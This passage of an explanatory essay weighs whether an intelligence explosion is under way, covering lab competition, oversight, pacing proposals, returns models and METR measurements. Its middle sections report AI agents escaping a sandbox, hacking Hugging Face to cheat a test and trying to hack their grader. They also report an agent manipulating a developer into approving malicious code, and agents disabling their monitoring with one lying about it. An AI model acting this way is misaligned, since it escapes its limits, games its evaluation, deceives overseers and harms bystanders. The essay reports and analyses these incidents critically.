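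Gradual loss of control would also be hard to detect by testing AI models one at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Because no single system causes this build-up, much of the protection would have to come from how people bring AI into the economy and whether the people it displaces can still support themselves.

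### How speed could weaken control

Speed can still be dangerous, most simply because people have less time to check each system. Suppose evaluators need 60 days to test a model thoroughly. If a company produces a new model every six months, it can use a tested one for four months before the next arrives. If it produces one every 45 days, the evaluators are still testing one model when the next is ready. If each model helps to build the next, a flaw that nobody has found yet may carry over.

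Testing falls behind only if it keeps taking the same amount of time. A company could speed it up by hiring more evaluators or automating some of their work, although some problems show up only after long use.

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He added that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

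He also argued that going slowly doesn't always help. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers need capable models and then enough time to study them. The danger depends on how fast the models' abilities grow relative to researchers' understanding of them, so a slow field in which nobody studied safety could be worse off than a fast one in which many people did.

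Competition can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both took their time and 1 if both rushed. If only one rushed, it would gain 4 and the other nothing. Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the comparison to the AI companies.

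In this example, the race causes both the speed and the carelessness. Even if everyone slowed down, companies could still skimp on safety to cut costs, so competition can weaken control even when technology advances slowly. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure in their gradual scenario, where businesses that keep strict human oversight lose out to those that don't.

People also hand over more work as AI improves. The amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produce, for example, has risen almost tenfold. If the same people had to read all of it in the same number of hours, they could give each line only about a tenth of the attention. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's work to become too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee. The most direct link between speed and control is that a person who has to approve every step slows the whole process to human speed, which gives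 a company in a hurry a strong reason to remove that person.

### What could keep people in control

AI can do some of the overseeing, since one system can monitor another faster than any person could. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly. But people would have to trust the AI that helps them control other AI, which is the difficulty Good's proviso raised.

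People don't always have to put much trust in an AI system. A small, simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read, however capable the system that wrote it. The same method doesn't work for business advice, because nobody can define honest advice as exactly as mathematicians can define a proof.

Companies can also slow deployment by holding back a finished model, releasing it to only a few customers, or limiting what it is allowed to do. This protects the public from a model's faults, but it offers less protection against trouble the model causes before release, during testing or while helping to build its successor.

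The rest of society may also slow change. Axios pointed out in August that companies must redesign how they work and governments must develop expertise, so even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology executive at Google, warned that AI is advancing too fast for political, economic and legal institutions to absorb. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A hospital's cautious purchasing department may delay a dangerous product, but it does not stop an AI system from breaking into the hospital's computers. AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin, have few departments this cautious.

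Narayanan makes a more precise version of the argument. He expects companies to hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-define work in between. People would then limit the speed of the whole process, which he considers good. They wouldn't need to check every task, as long as they oversaw the process as a whole at enough points.

Narayanan thinks this balance could break under "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people left in the process. He suggests that regulating this closed loop is more important and more practical than regulating superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. His reasoning explains why AI can speed up mathematics with little danger, while a similar speed-up in AI research could be much riskier.

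### Is an explosion the right thing to worry about?

Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He is "increasingly skeptical" that this is the right discussion to have.

Smith's own greatest fear is AI-assisted biological weapons. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he calls this the most pressing issue facing humanity. The human body, like computer code, has vulnerabilities. Natural viruses exploit them by accident, but people using AI could do so on purpose, and Smith thinks many people are willing to try.

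This danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because it would remain even if AI stopped improving once it could help design a deadly pathogen. It also doesn't require AI to escape human control, since someone who wants to start an epidemic might use a system that does exactly what they ask.

Speed still matters to Smith's case. If AI took ten years to reach that level, governments would have time to stockpile vaccines and tighten checks on laboratories, but if it took one year, they would have to rely on whatever was already in place. An intelligence explosion would therefore make the danger worse. But the danger could arise without one, so a government that planned only for an explosion could miss it.

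### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their operators' instructions came in mid-2026, when OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It kept the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate them from outside systems. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported on 21 July that the agents got out, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

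A month later, OpenAI published a longer account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also reached systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and a user's account on another service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission.

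These details don't fit well with the argument that speed leaves too little time to check, because OpenAI had weeks and its monitoring tool worked. They fit better with the argument about understanding, because people saw what the agents were doing but misjudged how serious it was. Pressure to keep up with competitors may have made them reluctant to stop, but the timeline alone can't show that.

People understandably connected the breach with the singularity, because agents had worked together, left the place where people had put them and attacked real companies, much as machines do in science fiction. The breach also came in the same weeks as a run of mathematical results, and the list that prompted Musk's post in July included both. It seems unlikely that the breach was a marketing stunt, since the story included employees overlooking warnings and an attack on another company, but Quiroz-Gutierrez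 reports that others dismissed it as one.

Marcus objects that a person at OpenAI launched the test, that ordinary safeguards were missing, and that a physical barrier between the test and the internet would have prevented the breach. "It was a drill," he writes. He is right that the breach was preventable, but a drill shouldn't harm bystanders, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part. The fact that simple precautions would have worked is also not very reassuring, because one of the world's leading AI companies didn't take them.

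Marcus adds that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. That people can still shut AI off is a good answer to anyone who says it has already escaped human control. But his point about greed is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is that shutting AI off will remain possible but everyone with the power to do it will have too much to lose.

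Brian Jackson objects that leaving a sandbox is different from setting one's own goals, and the OpenAI agents only left the sandbox. OpenAI failed to direct its agents for a while, but it could still stop them and change what it did next. Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training.

Jackson's distinction works well as a test of whether AI has become independent, but less well as a test of danger, because an agent can do great harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. He argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and it would not have needed to invent its own purpose to do so.

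Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the breach, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Axios reported that in one case, an Anthropic agent in an unusually permissive test created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, so the problem went well beyond one badly run test. But the count can't be used to work out how often the agents misbehaved, because it leaves out the times they behaved properly and any cases that OpenAI didn't notice or chose not to publish. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, so the growing total in the autumn doesn't mean that the agents were getting worse.

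Two further cases may matter more than the total. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that on 20 October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said one of them then falsely denied doing so. People can only stop an agent in time if they know what it is doing, so an agent that interferes with monitoring weakens control even if the off switch still works.

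### Proposals to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories could agree on this without agreeing that AI was already moving too fast. They were asking for more control over speed, which would be useful whether or not anyone slowed down. OpenAI endorsed the statement in similar terms, saying the world would need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman also said society might need time to "harden" against some of the new abilities.

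Amodei went further on 12 September, calling on companies to slow the pace at which they improved their models. He said this didn't mean halting training or technical progress, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that outsiders can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
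3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step would improve control however fast technology advances, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. The other two would also affect how fast it advances, and they need cooperation.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Musk and Altman both responded favourably.

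Musk's support suggests he thinks people still have some control over the pace of AI, even during what he calls the singularity. That is hard to reconcile with his description, in July, of AI's momentum as inexorable.

Critics asked why the companies didn't simply slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, a White House adviser, said they didn't need Washington's permission. Any one company can indeed slow down without permission, but in a prisoner's dilemma it falls behind if it does so alone. Rivals who agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

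Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race, and a company in the lead has a reason to like a plan that slows everyone.

### Amodei's November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

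The most interesting part for the theory of the singularity is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. That would allow at most about six generations of models a year with the shorter wait and four with the longer one, even before counting training time. Ord showed that no mathematical singularity can occur if the time between generations stays above some minimum, and this law would set such a minimum. Progress might still be very fast, because each generation could be a large improvement on the last. But people would have a fixed period to check each model, however quickly AI could otherwise build its successor.

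Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, far more than any company produces, so for now it barely limits their number. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how cautious Anthropic is willing to be on its own.

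Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an established company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Audits and evaluators do burden small companies more than large ones. Anthropic's share price also rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though investors might have had several reasons to buy.

Other parts of the plan are harder to explain this way. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally want a single national standard and a shield against liability. Capture could still happen later, once lobbyists started working on the details.

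Mowshowitz supports many of the proposals but objects to Anthropic's underlying strategy. Anthropic hopes to pull the industry towards safer practices by being a leader, but Mowshowitz argues that this encourages its rivals to race on ability as well as safety. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gains in safety don't justify the faster race.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the response to the plan outside Anthropic as chilly. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. VandeHei and Allen concluded that the builders of AI don't trust themselves to control it. The builders' fear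 is about losing control in the future, since a law requiring companies to wait would be useless if they had already lost it.

### Handing over decisions

People could also give up control on purpose. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

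According to Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trained its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

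Amodei's distinction is sound in clear cases. A passenger who lets a car drive can still choose the destination, and a city can ban driverless cars. Control depends on whether people can take back the decisions they hand over. A parliament could ignore an AI system's advice on a budget, but that might be much harder if it had dismissed its economists ten years earlier.

In the gradual scenario, it is harder to delegate tasks to AI without also letting it govern. A bank might let AI approve loans, a ministry might let it assess benefit claims, and a court might let it draft judgments. Each could describe this as delegating a task. If enough institutions did the same, AI would be making many of the decisions that shape people's lives, even though no voter or official had agreed to let it govern.

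## Is AI progress speeding up as an intelligence explosion requires?

AI already helps to build better AI, but an intelligence explosion also requires the improvements to keep arriving faster. Better AI speeds up research. However, researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Yudkowsky wrote a paper about which effect would be stronger and called it an open problem.

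### The returns condition

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and runs on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient.

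The length of each doubling then follows:

1. To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply the cumulative total by 2^(1/r).
2. To double it again, they must multiply the new, larger total by the same factor. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the first.
3. Throughout the second doubling, there are twice as many AI researchers as at the same stage of the first, so they do any given amount of research in half the time.

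Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 12, 34, 96, 272 | Slows sharply |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | Slows |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | Singular date after about 110 months |
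| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Singular date after about 41 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 12, 7.3, 4.4, 2.7 | Singular date after about 30 months |

When r is below 1, efficiency still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. (This r is a different number from the exponent in the growth equation kAʳ, although both have their threshold at 1. An r of 2 here corresponds to an exponent of 1.5 there.)

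In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord distinguishes two effects that lower r. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many people achieve less than twice as much. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Later ideas are also harder to find than earlier ones, which economists call "fishing out".

Ord also points out that a model like this describes an explosion of cheap labour rather than intelligence, because it tracks how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

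### What the calculation leaves out

Companies keep buying chips, which would make progress faster than the table suggests. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the computing power for experiments doesn't, many will have to wait for results. Because the calculation leaves out computing power, it could underestimate or overestimate the speed of progress.

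Experiments also take time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. With an r of 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth about two. So after 34 months and a 32-fold gain, the software would have to double in efficiency faster than companies could train a new model. Developers can make some improvements to a finished model much more quickly, so progress wouldn't necessarily stall. But as Ord showed, if each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, there is no singular date.

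The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a research note on these limits in July. In it, two researchers who had worked on the question with seven economists listed shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last (METR, 2026). They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of these and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people, including Musk, use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

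### Three feedback loops

Davidson and his co-authors work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They cite estimates of r from the research group Epoch AI, which run from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI software, and an estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the example, the singular date is more than nine years away if r is 1.2, and the second doubling alone takes almost three years if r is 0.4. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether r is above 1, and Davidson and his co-authors put the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50%.

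They add two other loops. AI could design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training models (about 3 months) | 50% | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making enough chips (many months) | 65% | 75% | 10⁶ |
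| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | 90% | 10⁵ |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the chances don't account for regulation or war. The slowest loop has the best chance of accelerating because it depends less on new ideas. If robots can build everything needed to make robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, which is enough for exponential growth. Any improvement in their design would then make growth faster than exponential, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

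An explosion could therefore start slowly. In one scenario, better software and chip designs alone can't sustain an acceleration, so progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots have built many more factories. Davidson and colleagues consider a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training takes time. That counts against most of what Vinge meant by a hard takeoff, which he thought would last a few hundred hours.

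### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In outline, it runs:

1. People will build AI that is as intelligent as a human.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards.
3. If that happens, AI far more intelligent than any human will follow soon after that.
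4. Therefore, there will be AI far more intelligent than any human.

Each step carries the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers things like wars, disasters and a decision to stop.

The third step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each new machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. The 25th would be almost eleven times as intelligent as the designers of the first. Like Good's, this argument fails if the gains shrink too quickly.

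Chalmers thought this possibility unlikely. He pointed out that fairly small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. On the scale of possible minds, Alan Turing's abilities differed only modestly from an average person's, but he helped design the computer.

The philosopher David Thorstad finds the case for the singularity "surprisingly thin", according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He objects to the strong claim that machines' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he argues that Chalmers conflates the ability to design things with intelligence. Turing's example shows that a clever person can design something important, but not that a slightly cleverer machine can design a proportionately cleverer one.

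This is a fair objection to the proportionality thesis, but a weaker one to the idea of a feedback loop. The loop requires AI to be good at designing AI, whether or not that ability amounts to general intelligence.

Thorstad's main objection is that returns diminish because good ideas become harder to find. The standard example is the computer chip. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

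The same figures show why ideas getting harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. Davidson and colleagues also cite a figure of about five for computing power per dollar. They expect a lower number for thinking alone, because the figure reflects all the inputs to hardware research, not only researchers' thinking.

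Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in what machines can do, such as in their chess ratings. But whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as that opponent, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the ratio of scores against a fixed opponent. Whether machine intelligence grows exponentially may have no definite answer until people agree on a unit for it, which is a good reason to measure the speed of research instead.

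Thorstad is also unpersuaded by Bostrom's argument that people and machines will put a lot of skilled design work into improving AI. He says that many of Bostrom's examples describe how AI might improve quickly without giving evidence that it will, and that others restate the hypothesis. This was a reasonable complaint about a 2014 book, but researchers have since begun to measure how quickly AI improves and how much of the work of improving it is done by AI.

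### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used recent data to argue that no explosion is near. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to be self-sustaining.

In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would lead to only 0.1 to 0.2 of another, so the reaction would die out after about 1.1 to 1.25 improvements in total, including the first.

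Naam argued that real AI research is harder than the tests AI models do well on. He also argued that companies have to spend exponentially more to keep progress going at the same pace, and that as ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He wrote that there were no signs that progress was speeding up.

He expected AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology. He admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same, and he called for better data. New data came out within six weeks and was evidence against his claim that progress was not accelerating.

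### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It works this out in three steps, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains:

1. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take anything from a few seconds to many hours.
2. They estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
3. They find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

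A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, though the model itself may not work for that long. People who need more reliability can use a stricter threshold, such as 80% success, which gives a shorter horizon.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check. At the newer rate, horizons grow about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older rate.

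Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. Over the 20 months between the two reports, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's estimate. But the two horizons aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks between the reports. It had to because the models were becoming too capable for the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

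These horizon estimates are uncertain. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

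The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the figures for how long the tasks take people. One plausible error could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be from about 12 to 62 hours. But an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change how quickly they double, and in every version of the analysis the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

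ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them sooner than others. If so, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be less than 3.6 months.

### A faster exponential or a hyperbola?

A fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months is an acceleration, but it doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps falling, and progress might instead have switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one.

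The figures from 2026 look more like a single switch to faster growth than a continuing acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's update early in the year, already put growth at about 10 times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time was still 3.6 months in November.

If time horizons had followed the example with an r of 2, starting from a 3.6-month doubling in January, the next three doublings would have taken about 2.5, 1.8 and 1.3 months. The horizon would have been doubling in less than a month by November, but nothing like that happened. With an r of 1.2, the doubling time would have fallen only to about 2.5 months, a change that would be hard to detect in such noisy data. METR's results are therefore evidence against a strong loop already operating at full strength, but not against a weak loop or one that starts later, when AI can do all the research.

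A change in training could also explain the switch without any feedback. Around 2024, companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing power and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November.

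Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, but had too little earlier data to detect one reliably.

METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this weakness could slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI, even if AI wrote perfect code. But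 Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score.

### Mathematical problems

The most dramatic acceleration has been in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in one year. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models.

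This is stronger evidence than the video Musk endorsed a few days earlier, because djbinder chose the problems by a stated rule. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. These shares are evidence against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

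OpenAI's release of 372 results in October supports the same conclusion. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model 4,000 major open problems. Of the 372 results, 63% fully solved a problem and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

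Thirty-two problems in six months is 16 times the record annual rate. But a fixed list of 100 can't measure acceleration for long. At that rate, AI and mathematicians would finish the other 68 in about 13 months, and the rate would then fall to zero however capable AI had become. If the remaining problems are harder, the rate might fall sooner, even while AI kept improving.

Mathematics is also only indirectly connected to the feedback loop, since a proof about prime numbers doesn't make the next model better. The results matter to the theory of an explosion mainly because they show how quickly AI can surpass experts at a difficult kind of research, at least where a computer can check the answers. AI research can be checked this way to some extent, because a test score shows whether a new training method works, but running the test can take weeks and a lot of computing power.

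### How much AI research does AI do?

Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, up from less than 5% before the company released an early version of its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people.

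Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered a case in which engineers spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that has to keep pace with it, such as planning experiments. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI speeds up the other work too, or that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. A commenter on Kwa's post described the second possibility. His team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

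In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a more direct measure of the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. It also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of the research and development work. The share at the highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale was zero, according to Narayanan.

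Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things, and that none amounts to an intelligence explosion. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release products somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects something similar in research, where individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen that slowdown if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

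People at AI companies still decide which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and what to build next. Companies find these tasks the hardest to automate, because nobody knows for months whether a research direction was right, and a model can't easily learn from rewards that arrive so late. But Narayanan's comparison with other fields is less convincing for AI research than for most science, because AI companies can measure their progress with each new model.

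### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data.

The main evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's earlier scores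 may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may do less well on tests than on real work.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that extra computing power for training did not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

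In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the rate of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Suppose better software and more computing power each contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without buying chips faster, researchers must get three units from software. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, tripling software progress with the same computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra suggests that AI may be speeding up researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

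Such reports can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their effect. Cotra's calculation is more useful because it starts from measured progress, though it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

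By the same arithmetic, making progress four times as fast as it originally was would require software to contribute seven units a year, which takes 49 times the original labour. Going from nine times to 49 means increasing labour more than fivefold, even if ideas get no harder to find. AI might provide that increase, since it appears to have provided the first tenfold increase quickly. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

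But METR compared only two periods, so it found only one change of speed. Like the fall in the doubling time of time horizons, this could be a switch to a faster exponential. The speed-up contradicts Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, but it doesn't refute his estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a weak loop would also speed up progress before the effect levelled off.

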